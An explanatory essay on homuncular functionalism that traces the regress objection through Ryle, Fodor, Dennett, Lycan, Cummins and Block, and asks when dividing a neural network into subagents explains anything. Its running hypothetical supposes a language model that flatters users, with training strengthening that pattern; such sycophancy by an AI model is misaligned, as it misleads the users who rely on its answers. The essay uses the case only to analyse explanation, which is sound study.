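# Homuncular functionalism and when dividing an agent into subagents explains anything

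## The regress of inner agents, and what a decomposition is

Homuncular functionalism is the view in philosophy of mind that a mind is an organised hierarchy of subsystems, each simpler than the one it belongs to, and that describing this hierarchy explains what the mind can do. Daniel Dennett and William Lycan gave the view its best-known form from the 1970s on. In this context, a "homunculus" (Latin for "little man") is a part of a mind described as if it had abilities of its own, such as recognising, remembering or deciding.

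People ordinarily talk about minds in much the same way. A man who breaks his diet says that part of him wanted the cake. People now also say that a trained artificial neural network "is really several agents". Such a claim may explain the behaviour or only redescribe it. The oldest objection to inner agents is that they lead to an infinite regress. This objection defeats some of these claims but not others, so it helps to know exactly how it works.

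### The inner viewer

Vision is the plainest case. Light forms an image on the retina, at the back of the eye. Suppose a theorist says that a person sees because something inside the head looks at this image. Looking is a kind of seeing, so the theorist now owes an account of how the inner viewer sees. If a second, smaller viewer inside the first looks at a second image, the same question returns, and it returns at every later step. Dennett, in a remark that Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* quotes, describes a little man who watches a screen with "the full powers of human vision". Such a viewer already has the whole capacity that needed explaining. (A capacity is simply something a system can do, such as seeing or recognising a face.)

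Philosophers often compare the inner viewer to a joke in Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), in which examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a sleeping virtue, whose nature is to put the senses to sleep. The chorus cheers him, though his answer only restates the effect as a property of the drug.

The comparison is inexact because, as Sober (1982) pointed out in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, Molière's candidate says something true. Opium does have some property that makes people sleep, though his answer tells us almost nothing about it. The claim that there is a little man in the head says much more, but it is false. If surgeons opened a skull and found him there, they would learn a great deal, including why this person is now seeing this page. They would still not know what seeing is, because the little man sees too. Sober therefore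 separates explaining a single event from explaining a kind of event. An inner agent may explain the event without explaining the kind. Someone who says that a network contains a "deceiver" could likewise mean to explain one false answer, or to explain what deceiving consists in for a network, which is much harder.

### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Ryle (1949) used the same kind of regress to argue against a theory he called the "intellectualist legend". On this theory, a person acts intelligently only by first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out. A chef, for example, must recite the recipe to himself before he cooks, and a chess player must run over the rules and tactical maxims before she moves.

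But people can consider rules well or badly. Ryle imagines a hero about to swim out to a drowning man, and asks why a moral imperative comes to the hero's mind and not a cooking recipe. If he chose the imperative sensibly, then according to the legend, he must first have considered how best to choose, and that earlier act requires another before it. Applying the rule raises the same difficulty, because rules are general and situations are particular. A soldier who accepts every strategic principle in Clausewitz may still make a poor general.

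Ryle's regress argument assumes that every intelligent act follows an intelligent act of considering, and that considering is itself an act. If both are true, every intelligent act requires another before it, so none can begin. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, recounts that Ian Gallie pointed out in 1948 that the regress depends on how the first premise is meant. If it is a definition of intelligence, it also covers acts of considering and the regress follows, though Gallie thought such a definition too silly to need refuting. If it means only that practical acts do in fact have intelligent thoughts behind them, those thoughts may have some other source, and no regress begins. Later readers also complained that Ryle had attacked a position nobody held, but Kremer names people who defended something very close to it in print, including G. F. Stout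 and Susan Stebbing. Whoever is right about the history, Gallie's logical point holds for inner viewers too, since an explanation leads to a regress only if it requires the same ability again at every step.

Ryle avoided the regress by denying that intelligent action needs an extra inner act. On his view, a person acts intelligently by acting in a certain manner, ready to catch slips and learn from others' example. He pointed out that witty people cannot state the rules by which they make jokes, and that people reasoned soundly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning.

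Many psychologists of the time took a similar approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) lists the regress among the things that behaviourism promised to avoid. Behaviourists explained conduct by dispositions to respond to stimuli, without inner representations, so they needed no inner agent to interpret them. This approach had a serious drawback, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what else that person believes and wants. In the encyclopedia's example, Gene believes that it will rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. Psychologists brought inner states back to account for this dependence, which renewed the threat of a regress.

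Functionalism grew out of this return to inner states. It holds that a state is a mental state of a certain kind because of its role in a system, not because of what the system is made of. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and the desire to be rid of the state. On this view, a silicon creature with a state in that role would be in pain. This account defines pain but does not explain how any system can have states that play such roles. Homuncular functionalists try to explain this by describing the system's organised parts.

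### Two early replies

The psychologist Fred Attneave published a defence of homunculi in 1961. *Reductionism ad absurdum*, a critique by Nizami (2017), quotes passages in which Attneave says that a regress threatens "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". He argued that once a theorist places some processes outside the homunculus, it does less than the whole person, and the theorist has begun, however crudely, to sort out the functions of the brain. He even allowed homunculi inside homunculi, so long as each had an outer layer of functions that the next smaller one lacked.

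This stops the regress because each homunculus has fewer functions than the person or homunculus containing it. Suppose a person has five functions, one of which happens outside the homunculus. The homunculus has the other four, the one inside it has three, and so on down to one. If the homunculus were instead an inner viewer posited to explain vision, it and every homunculus inside it would have all five functions, and the regress would continue.

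Nizami thinks the scheme fails anyway. He argues that if a homunculus with two functions leaves one of them to the homunculus inside it, it controls only the other, and that the same holds all the way up, so there is no single controller. He adds that neurons cannot sit inside other neurons. Neither point restores the regress. A series in which every level does one job is a division of labour, and functions can form a hierarchy without physical nesting, as Nizami's own example of the commanders in an army division shows.

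His complaint is stronger when applied to the last member of the series. Attneave supposed that for any behaviour at least one neuron "decides" whether to begin it. If "decides" has its everyday meaning, the neuron is still a small intelligent agent. If it means only that the neuron fires when its inputs pass some threshold, the neuron needs no intelligence, but someone must still explain how a collection of such firings amounts to a decision. Attneave's condition therefore makes the series finite without ensuring that its last member is a mechanism.

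Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, took a different approach. The philosophers Stich and Nichols call it perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent cannot consciously consult. Fodor's example is tying one's shoes. He imagines a little man who keeps a library in the person's head. When the person means to tie her shoes, the little man fetches the right volume and reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button labelled with the same words, which works a train of wheels, cogs, levers and hydraulic machinery, and the hand takes hold of the lace. He continues through the instructions until he reads the word "end", then returns the book to the library.

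Fodor answered the obvious objection, that nobody has explained the little man, by saying that the explanation lies in the instructions, not the little man, because they specify what a person has to do to tie a shoe. He called the little man a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply the instructions, and admitted that he knew of no correct theory of those faculties. A theorist can also break the stand-in down. In Fodor's example, a shop foreman might be in charge of grasping a lace and supervise workers who search the senses for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand.

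Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, reads the shoe-tying story as a farce that repeats Molière's ridicule for modern readers. The story is comic, but Fodor went on to defend it. Unlike the answer Molière's doctor gives, which would not help anyone make a sleeping drug, the little man's book could teach someone who had never seen a shoelace how to tie one.

Fodor also had an answer to Ryle. He first concedes that the library holds a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently. If speaking well needed separate instructions, following those well would need more, without end. "Well" describes how the little man performs and is not a further task for him. But his ability to read and obey instructions at all still needs explaining. Kremer notes that Fodor, and later the philosopher Jason Stanley, blocked the regress here with automatic mechanisms, which are sources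 of intelligent acts but are not themselves intelligent. Replacing a homunculus with such a mechanism is called "discharging" it, and Dennett and Lycan made this a general procedure.

### Decompositions, subagents and networks

Fodor's story has the form of a decomposition, which is an account of a capacity in terms of parts, what each part does, and how the parts connect. The capacity is shoe-tying. The parts are the library, the reader, the control panel and the machinery of the hand, and the connections run from page to reader to button to movement. Without the connections, the list of parts would not explain how a shoe gets tied.

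A subagent, more specifically than a homunculus, is a part of an agent that someone describes as having goals, or beliefs and goals. Fodor's reader is a homunculus because he reads and obeys, but he need not be a subagent, since the story would work just as well if he wanted nothing. Software developers also use "subagent" for a helper program that an AI system starts to do part of a job. That is a separate program with its own instructions, and no one disputes that it exists. The disputed claims are about agents inside a single mind or network.

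A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a picture or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each made of many simple units. In a basic design, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, for instance that any negative sum becomes zero. The result is the unit's activation. A unit with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1 has an activation of 0.5; if the second input rises to 2, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is zero. Each layer's activations are the input to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights. A program measures how far the outputs are from what the trainers want and shifts each weight slightly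 in the direction that should reduce the error, over an enormous number of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Usually nobody decides beforehand what a given unit will do, so researchers who want to know the parts of a network have to look for them. They record activations, and they also make interventions, which means deliberately changing one part to see what else changes.

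### Possible, real and explanatory divisions

If a language model sometimes flatters its users and sometimes corrects them, someone might propose that it contains two subagents, a Flatterer and a Critic. This proposal could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

The claim that an agent divides into subagents could mean only that we can write such a division down. For example, we can credit every flattering reply to the Flatterer and every correction to the Critic, and say that the stronger of the two wins each time. This description fits every conversation on record, but it would have fitted any other set of conversations equally well. This is the root of the triviality charge, the objection that such a division exists for every system and so reveals nothing about this one.

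If the division is real, the network must contain distinct weights, or distinct patterns of activation, that behave as the two subagents supposedly do. Researchers can test this by suppressing the activations attributed to the Flatterer. Flattery should then become rare while corrections and grammar stay roughly as they were. If the flattery continues, or if the model stops producing sentences, they have not found a Flatterer in those activations.

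Whether the division explains anything depends on the capacity in question, which people who make such claims often leave unstated. Suppose the capacity is the ability to tell when a user wants praise. An explanation would describe which features of the user's message the Flatterer responds to, what it does with them, and how the result outweighs the Critic's. Even if both parts are real, "the Flatterer notices" only restates the ability, as Molière's "dormitive virtue" restates opium's power to cause sleep. Many real divisions don't provide such an explanation. For example, dividing a forty-layer network between the twentieth and twenty-first layers gives two real halves but explains nothing about flattery.

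Fodor's case suggests that a division could, in part, explain a capacity without being real. No little man exists, but the instructions may still be a correct account of how someone ties her shoes. They are correct only if something in her actually goes through those steps. People tie the same bow by different methods, so a manual can describe a way to tie it without describing how she does it. Some of the account therefore has to match the system, but this need not be the part that mentions an agent. In Fodor's story, the instructions and the machinery have to be right, while a better theory would remove the little man.

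## How Dennett and Lycan divide a mind into simpler parts

Fodor kept his little man as a stand-in for faculties that nobody could yet describe. Dennett offered a general method for replacing such stand-ins with machinery. Dennett (1974) wrote in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* that psychology must not explain intelligence in terms of intelligence, and any such method has to meet this requirement. A theorist breaks this rule by positing clever homunculi that control the nervous system, or by attributing the intelligence of living things to an intelligent Creator, whose own intelligence then needs explaining.

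### Dennett's procedure

Dennett described the method in *Brainstorms* (1978), a collection of essays, and he took it from the way programmers then worked in artificial intelligence. In a passage that Gessell and De Brigard quote in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (2018), a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer starts with an "intentional" description, which in philosophy means one that credits a thing with states that are about something, such as beliefs, purposes or understanding. From there the procedure runs as follows:

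1. State the capacity to explain, in psychological words if necessary. Here it is understanding questions in English.
2. Divide the system into subsystems and give each one a task, again in psychological words. Dennett's programmer has evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers.
3. Draw a flow chart of the connections, so that a reader can see what each subsystem passes on and to which other one.
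4. Divide each subsystem in the same way, into homunculi less clever than itself.
5. Stop when a machine could do each of the remaining jobs.

In Dennett's examples of the last stage, the homunculi only add and subtract, or need just enough intelligence to "pick the larger of two numbers when directed to".

Dennett compares the flow chart to the organisation chart of a committee. Each box specifies what its occupant has to do but not how, as if the theorist had put a little man, or homunculus, there to do the job. This is harmless at an early stage if the theorist later discharges the homunculus by dividing him until only machines are left. In passages that Nizami quotes, Dennett warns that a psychology with undischarged homunculi will end in a circle or a regress, and adds that if a program works, we can be certain that none remain in it.

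That certainty comes from the computer, which performs only simple operations. If a program answers questions in English, some arrangement of those operations is enough to answer them, whatever names the programmer gave to the boxes. This does not show that people answer questions in the same way, just as a shoe-tying manual does not show how a particular person ties her shoes.

Dennett started from the whole mind because he doubted that psychologists could start from the smallest parts. Behaviourists had tried to build everything from links between stimulus and response, which he thought were the wrong building blocks. Others had started with the signals of single neurons. He allowed that these might be the right blocks, but thought they were too numerous and their interactions too complicated for anyone to work up from them to a mind. He hoped that repeated division from the top would reach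 parts that biologists recognise. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still called the procedure "basically right", though he had come to regret its picture of neurons as obedient clerks.

### A face recogniser, level by level

Lycan, who named homuncular functionalism, made up an example that shows how the levels fit together. *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes it in detail. A person sees a friend, Ann, recognises her face and says her name. A theorist who explains this by saying that the person contains a face recogniser has so far only restated what the person can do.

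One level down, the face recogniser has five parts. A viewpoint locator determines whether the face is seen from the left, the right or the front. An analyser uses this result to code the face's features. A librarian compares the code with codes in memory and, if one matches, reads its identification tag. The librarian hands the tag to a public relations officer, who instructs a motor subroutine to speak the name. This level explains why recognition depends on memory and how it could fail in different ways. If the link between the librarian and the public relations officer broke, for example, the person would know the face but be unable to name it. But coding the features and comparing the codes are still tasks that require intelligence.

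At the next level, the analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which turns each square of the grid into a 0 or a 1. Suppose the grid has nine squares, a dark square counts as 1, and Ann's face today gives 110010011. Lycan leaves the librarian's method open, but it could count the squares on which two codes match. Today's code matches Ann's stored code, 110010001, in eight places and that of another friend, Ben, 011110010, in five. The librarian can therefore consist of a counter and a comparer that picks the larger of 8 and 5. The comparer does the job of Dennett's dullest clerk. Neither part needs to know what a face is. The theorist still has to explain how the scanner tells dark from light and how the comparer tells that 8 is more than 5.

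The fourth level answers both questions. The scanner is a light meter with a device that reports 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The comparer works on numbers in binary notation, where 8 is 1000 and 5 is 0101. It reads both from the left, and at the first digit where they differ, the number with the 1 is larger. Here they differ at the first digit, so 8 is larger. A circuit that gives a signal when one input is on and the other is off can do this, and an engineer can build one from a few switches. Below this level are the light-sensitive chemicals in the meter and the current in the switches, which chemists and physicists can explain without mentioning faces, codes or numbers.

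The example shows that a series of ordinary steps can lead from "recognises Ann" to "passes current when this switch is closed" without reintroducing the whole ability at any step. It gives no evidence about brains, and Lycan did not claim that anyone recognises faces this way. A real recogniser with nine squares would mistake many people for one another.

### Whether the procedure assumes the regress away

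Nizami denies that Dennett has removed any homunculi. Nizami defines a homunculus as something that contains another homunculus with the same abilities. He therefore argues that Dennett, by making each homunculus stupider than the last, changes the meaning of the word and does not address the original problem.

This is true of Nizami's homunculi, but Dennett never needed homunculi of that kind. In the face recogniser, the theorist posits a librarian because something has to compare codes. Comparing codes doesn't require the ability to recognise faces, and the librarian can do it without a second librarian with the same ability inside it.

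Nizami's other argument is harder to answer. He points out that whole people pick the larger of two numbers and say yes or no. He also quotes Joseph Margolis, who reviewed Dennett's argument in 1980 and objected that however simple and numerous we make the parts, we still describe them in intentional terms. For example, an adder still adds, and adding seems to be about numbers.

The comparing circuit has two inputs, each on or off, and gives a signal only when the first is on and the second is off. Anyone who knows this can predict everything the circuit will do, and assuming that it wants to find the larger number adds nothing to the prediction. The circuit therefore does its job without intelligence, which is all that discharge requires.

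But Margolis has a point about the word "number". An engineer could wire the same circuit into a burglar alarm that signals when the front door is open and the back door is shut. The switches alone don't determine whether the circuit compares digits or monitors doors. In a computer, the designer and the user decide this, which is why the philosopher John Searle has argued that computation requires someone to interpret it. Discharging a homunculus therefore explains how a part can do its job without being clever, but not what makes its states about faces or numbers. Lycan tried to explain that by appealing to what a part is for.

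Nizami also argues that every computer has a homunculus, the programmer, in whose mind all the planning and debugging take place. The programmer's intelligence explains why the program exists but not how it runs, since the program can still recognise Ann when the programmer is absent. The objection does raise a fair question about how brains came to exist without a programmer. Dennett's own remark about an intelligent Creator rules out a Creator as the answer.

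Nizami's last complaint is about the order of the parts. Dennett wrote that rawer representations need more sophisticated users, so parts that work on heavily processed material can be simpler. Nizami replies that this puts the stupidest homunculi deepest in the brain, while physiologists expect processing to become more sophisticated on the way in from the eye. Both can be right, because Dennett is describing how much work is left for a part to do, and the physiologists are describing how much processing has already been done. The comparer has little to do because so much processing has gone into the 8 and the 5 it receives. Someone who had to name Ann from patches of light would have a much harder job.

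Dennett has not divided a whole person in this way. Margolis asked him to show that the conscious and cognitive capacities of people break down into those of homunculi "without remainder", and nobody has done so. The procedure describes what a finished explanation would look like, but theorists have to find out whether each capacity has one. In a separate dispute over whether the parts must always be simpler than the whole, Sober and Figdor both think Dennett asked for too much.

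### How much an analysis explains

Some divisions that satisfy Dennett's rule are still hardly worth making. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, offered a way to compare divisions. His account covers explanation in biology and psychology generally and does not use homunculi.

Cummins distinguishes two ways to explain why a thing behaves as it does. One is to apply general laws. For example, Archimedes' principle and the laws of motion explain why a cork released under water rises, given that it weighs less than the water it displaces. The other is to analyse a capacity into simpler capacities of the system or its parts that, organised in the right way, make up the original one. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe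 in which no single instruction takes any skill. Cummins thinks an analysis should ideally continue until general laws explain the simplest capacities. Dennett's analysis stops at a similar point, where a machine takes over.

This gives Cummins a definition of "function". Suppose an analysis adequately explains a capacity of a system, partly by citing a part's ability to do F in that system. Then the part has the function of doing F, relative to that analysis. The heart has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the body transports food, oxygen and waste. Without such an analysis, pumping is just one of the many things the heart does, along with making a noise and taking up room in the chest.

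Cummins's test case is the noise made by a mammal's circulatory system. Each part makes its own sound, and together the sounds form a "circulatory noise" that can vary in tempo. The heart accounts for the changes in tempo because it can beat at different rates. Nobody would conclude from this that the heart's function is to throb audibly at different speeds, even though the account is presumably true and has the form of an analysis, with a capacity, parts, and a contribution from each.

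To say what is wrong with the case, Cummins proposes three measures of how interesting an analysis is:

- how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain;
- how different in kind they are from it;
- how complex an organisation the analysis attributes to the system.

The measures are related, because the simpler the parts are and the less they resemble the whole, the more elaborate their organisation must be to produce it. The analysis of the circulatory noise does badly by every measure, because it only divides the noise into smaller noises sounding at once. An analysis that breaks solving logic problems down into storing ones and zeros does well. Cummins admits that these are differences of degree, with no sharp line between analyses worth giving and those that aren't, and says that this may disappoint philosophers but can't be helped.

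By these measures, Lycan's face recogniser is a good analysis. Reporting that a square is dark is much less sophisticated than recognising Ann, and quite unlike it, so nearly all of the explanation comes from how the parts are arranged. By contrast, the analysis of the language model into a Flatterer and a Critic is close to the circulatory noise example. To flatter a user, the Flatterer has to understand the message, judge what would please, and write fluent English, which are the same abilities that needed explaining in the model. The only organisation is that the stronger of the two wins. Dividing the Flatterer further could improve the proposal, but its interest would then come from that further division.

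Cummins's measures don't show whether an analysis is true. An invented analysis can do as well on them as a correct one, and Lycan's does. Cummins's definition of function adds the requirement that the parts really have the capacities the analysis cites, which someone has to check.

### Lycan's departments and levels

Lycan kept Dennett's procedure and made it a theory of what a mind is. He developed the theory in a 1981 article, *Form, Function and Feel*, and in his book *Consciousness* (1987). In Johnson's account of the book, a person is something like an institution whose departments are psychological capacities. Each department has its own staff of homunculi, and psychologists explain what a department does by identifying its homunculi and what they do for one another.

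Functionalists had often borrowed a picture from computing, in which the mind is software and the brain is the hardware that runs it. Lycan replaced these two levels with many. Organisms consist of cells, cells of molecules, and molecules of atoms, and scientists find different kinds of generalisations at each level. "Function" and "structure" are then relative terms, so it isn't useful to ask whether the scanner in the face recogniser is software or hardware. The scanner is part of the analyser's structure, but it also has a function, which is to code squares, and a structure of its own, which includes a light meter. The light meter in turn has a function and a structure.

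Lycan also held that purpose comes in degrees. Descriptions in terms of purpose fit a face recogniser very well, an analyser or a scanner less well, and a light-sensitive chemical hardly at all. If he is right, no particular level separates mind from mechanism, and Margolis was wrong to expect a single step from the intentional to the non-intentional.

Johnson objects that Lycan confuses being made of something with being that thing under another description. A cell is made of molecules, so the two belong to different levels. But a carrier of hereditary information is a stretch of DNA, described by what it does, rather than something made of genes that are made of DNA. Johnson thinks psychological capacities are like the carrier, so dividing a face recogniser into a librarian and an analyser, and then dividing those, will never by itself reach neurons. At some point someone has to identify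 the librarian with certain neurons and what they do.

The objection seems right about that step. A flow chart can be correct even if its boxes don't correspond to separate parts of the brain, because the same neurons may carry out the functions of several boxes, or many scattered neurons may carry out the function of one. So a theorist who says that the librarian is in a particular place in the brain is making a further claim, which needs its own evidence.

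### Block's crowd and the appeal to selection

Lycan added a condition on what counts as a part. He held that natural selection gives a department or homunculus its function, and that this function makes it the kind of thing it is. The best reason for such a condition comes from the philosopher Ned Block's objection to a simpler form of functionalism, on which having a mind means following the right table of instructions.

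In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block explains such tables with a two-state machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If the machine receives a nickel (five cents) in the first state, it gives nothing and moves to the second. If it receives another nickel there, it gives a Coke and returns to the first. A dime (ten cents) buys a Coke in either state, with a nickel in change if the machine was in the second. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, and anything that follows it is a machine of this type. According to the form of functionalism that Block attacks, a vastly longer table describes you, and each of your mental states is a state in that table.

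Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show the signals from the senses. Each man has one task. One, for instance, waits until the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then presses output button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together, the men carry out your entire table. Block then replaces them with the billion people of China, who have two-way radios, read the current state from satellites, and run the body for an hour. If carrying out your table is enough to have your mental states, this system has them. Block doubts that it has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything, such as pain.

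The case challenges Dennett's procedure. Each little man's task is so simple that a machine could do it, so the crowd contains no undischarged homunculi. If the body the crowd runs still feels nothing, then a system can be made of stupid parts that together behave exactly like a person and yet lack a person's mind.

Gessell and De Brigard reply that Block's objection doesn't apply to Dennett, because Dennett required only that two creatures with the same mental states share a description from the intentional stance, not that they share a machine table. In what he called the intentional stance, we predict a system's behavior by ascribing to it the beliefs and goals it ought to have and assuming that it acts on them. This separates Dennett from the theory Block attacked, but it gives him no reason to exclude the crowd. The crowd-run body behaves as you do, so the same beliefs and goals would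 predict its behavior equally well.

A homuncular functionalist can answer that the crowd has the wrong organisation. It is a single layer of a billion clerks, with no viewpoint locator, librarian or other departments. Block himself notes that psychological theories true of us need not be true of such a system. But the officials could easily reorganise the crowd by setting up a department of viewpoint location and a library, then dividing each in turn until every citizen had the job of one small part. The crowd's organisation would then match yours at every level the theorist chooses to describe.

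The philosopher Hilary Putnam, thinking of swarms of bees, had tried to exclude such systems with a rule that nothing capable of feeling pain can divide into parts that are each capable of it. Block shows that the rule excludes too much, because a whole can have a mind even if its parts have minds too. He imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons so accurately that the ships behave like ordinary matter. If a person ate food made of this matter for a few years, her body would consist mostly of spaceships. Her nerve cells would work just as before, and it is hard to believe that she would have stopped feeling pain.

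Lycan's condition concerns a part's history instead. The parts of your visual system do what they do because creatures with such parts survived and reproduced. The citizens of China have no such history as parts of a mind, so on Lycan's view they aren't a librarian or an analyser, however closely they behave like one. The condition also helps with the circuit that might be comparing digits or watching doors, because a part's history can settle which of its effects is its job. It also makes sense of failure. Bauer (2007) points out in *Normativity without Artifice* that if a function is a job, a part can do that job well or badly. A damaged librarian who hands out the wrong names still has the job of handing out the right ones.

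The condition raises problems, however. The officials in Block's story gave every citizen a task, so the citizens do have functions of the kind a designer confers. If those functions count, the condition fails to exclude the crowd. If only natural selection can confer the right sort of function, then the parts of a computer lack it, and so does the programmer's committee with which Dennett began. A perfect copy of you, assembled by chance this morning, would answer to your name and describe your childhood home, but it would have no evaluators or rememberers either.

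History also doesn't seem able to account for feeling. If such crowds had evolved over millions of years, they would meet the condition, but someone who doubted that the original crowd could feel pain would probably doubt it just as much of them. Block concedes that intuitions of this kind often mislead us, and that a brain, as a lump of "quivering gray stuff", looks no more capable of feeling than a crowd does. He replies that we know creatures with brains have feelings because we are such creatures, while for the crowd we have only its behaviour, which the officials arranged to copy ours. The copying explains the crowd's screams and winces even if it feels no pain. This is a serious objection to the claim that homuncular functionalism explains feeling, but a much weaker one to the claim that a hierarchy of parts explains a capacity such as naming Ann, since a crowd that named her correctly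 would have that capacity whether or not it felt anything.

### Selection, training and parts that nobody designed

Cummins rejects the appeal to selection altogether. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, he argues, biologists would still say that the wings have the function of enabling flight, and would still want to know how the bones and muscles make flight possible. He also thinks that many people misunderstand what selection explains. Some single-celled organisms that live in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small organ that expels the excess water that seeps in. Related species in the sea have the same organ, even though they have no excess water to expel. An organism has the organ because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies it, and mutations alter such plans whether or not the result is useful. In Cummins's view, selection can only remove bad plans from the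 population, not produce good ones.

Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, disagrees about the role of selected functions in science. She accepts that they have no causal power of their own, but argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal, proper function to explain how a complex system operates, and that this may well be selected function. The two positions are closer than they seem. We can explain how a healthy heart moves blood by knowing only what its parts can do and how they connect, but we need a standard of proper function to say that another heart is failing.

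Trained neural networks make the dispute practical, because no programmer divided them into evaluators and rememberers. In *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP*, Lycan (1991) connected his theory with such networks, then often called "parallel distributed processing", or PDP. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks of this kind have learned to recognize faces, so Lycan's own example has a real counterpart among them.

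Homuncular functionalism was always meant to apply to brains, which have no designer, so the lack of one doesn't by itself count against it. In one respect, networks suit Lycan's condition better than organisms do. A mutation occurs whether or not it will help, whereas training makes only changes that should reduce the error. A weight's contribution to the output is therefore one of the causes of its value, so Cummins's complaint about the vacuole doesn't carry over. If the people rating a model's replies preferred flattering ones, and training strengthened some pattern of activation because it led to such replies, there is a good case that the pattern has the function of producing flattery, although nobody intended it.

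However, training adjusts all the weights together, and the error depends only on the final output. Training doesn't require each job to stay in one place. Two groups of units may share a job, one group may do several, and some patterns may be by-products that make no difference to the error, like the noise of the heart. Dennett's programmer could read the boxes off the design, but for a trained network, a chart with a librarian in it is a hypothesis, and someone has to check whether anything in the network does the librarian's job.

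Even a successful search would establish less than people often claim. The heart has the function of pumping blood, by both Cummins's and Lycan's definitions, but it has no wish to pump. Similarly, a pattern of activation could have the function of producing flattery without having any goals. It would then be a part of the network but not a subagent.

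## Whether the parts must be simpler than the whole

Dennett's procedure requires every homunculus to be less clever than the one it belongs to. Lycan, in a passage that Figdor quotes, likewise asks for a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented". This rule excludes the kind of part that started the regress of inner viewers, one with all the abilities of the whole. But biologists and engineers often explain what a whole does by pointing to a part that does the same thing, without being accused of starting a regress. Either minds are an exception or the rule is stricter than it needs to be.

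### Planets and parasites

The philosopher Richard Rorty noticed this discrepancy in 1979, and Sober built his argument on it. Outside psychology, a part can do the same thing as the whole. An animal may be able to digest its food because a parasite inside it does, and planets revolve, as do the components of their atoms. Sober joked that if repetition ruined explanations only in psychology, stupidity would be the mark of the mental. He doubted that minds are special in this way and looked for another possible problem with clever homunculi.

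Some explanations are empty because they cannot be true. If biologists defined an organism's fitness as the number of offspring it actually has, they could not explain that number by its fitness, since nothing explains itself. Explaining a person's behavior by a clever homunculus doesn't have this fault. He and the person are different things, and his looking at an image could cause her to walk around a wall. Nor is the claim that he exists true but trivial, like the claim that opium causes sleep because it has a power to cause sleep.

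Sober explains the fault by distinguishing between explaining a single event and explaining a kind of event. Philosophers call a single thing or event a token and its kind a type. An animal's digesting a particular meal is a token, and digestion is a type. The parasite can explain why this animal digested this meal, but not what digestion is, because the parasite digests too. Explaining digestion requires knowing what laws govern how organisms get energy from their surroundings, and how those laws apply to both host and parasite.

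The parasite is the better of the two examples. A planet orbits the sun because of the sun's gravity and its own motion, not because of the movements inside its atoms. A gut organism, however, can do the digesting. Many termites depend on microbes to break down the wood they eat, and if you killed the microbes, the termites would starve even with plenty of wood. That would confirm the token explanation. A chemist who wanted to know how wood gets digested would also learn to study the microbes, so finding the same capacity in a part can still narrow a search.

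If Sober is right, whether positing a clever part explains anything depends on the question being asked. He also concluded that Dennett was wrong to call it a category mistake to say that a part of a person sees, believes or wants. If surgeons could in principle find a little man who sees, then the claim that a part sees may be false, but it isn't a category mistake.

### Freud's clever unconscious

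Margolis (1980), in *The Trouble with Homunculus Theories*, distinguished three ways of describing the parts of a mind in mental terms. A theorist can treat the descriptions as a convenience, without claiming that the parts really have beliefs or information. She can try, as Dennett did, to analyse everything a person thinks and wants into the workings of the parts. Or she can say that the parts have much the same mental states as a person, as Margolis thought Freud, Chomsky and Fodor did in different ways. He argued that Dennett's approach either depends on treating the descriptions as a convenience or achieves nothing.

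Freud's theory is a useful test of the rule. According to the objection Figdor reports, Freud explained both simple and complicated behaviour by an unconscious that was itself very complex. Many psychologists rejected the theory, but not because they thought the unconscious was too clever. In Freud's account of dreams, for instance, a censor disguises forbidden wishes before they reach the dreamer. The censor has to understand a wish well enough to object to it, which is a sophisticated ability for a part. But if people did have such a censor, it would explain why a man who resents his brother dreams about a drowned dog. The theory isn't circular, because it explains strange dreams and the censor doesn't dream. It doesn't explain how anything can understand a wish, and a Freudian who wanted to explain that would have to show how the censor does it.

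Margolis concluded that neither a theory of whole persons nor a theory of their parts explains enough alone, and that a psychologist has to describe the parts as parts of a person and show how they help explain what the person does. Cummins set much the same condition when he defined a part's function by its contribution to a capacity of the whole. Neither condition limits how intelligent a part can be.

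### The same capacity in a dog and in its neurons

Figdor goes further and denies that it is a fallacy to give a part the capacity of the whole. She points out that a machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and that a monkey learns to grab and release vines partly because neurons in its brain release the chemical glutamate.

These cases are harmless because the explanation doesn't depend on the part doing the same thing as the whole, but that also limits what they prove. The camshaft's job is to open the valves, and a device that slid them open sideways would work just as well. The explanation of how the machine lifts boxes therefore doesn't depend on the camshaft also lifting something. By contrast, the inner viewer's own seeing has to make the person see. Figdor thus needs examples in which a part has the same capacity that psychologists want to explain.

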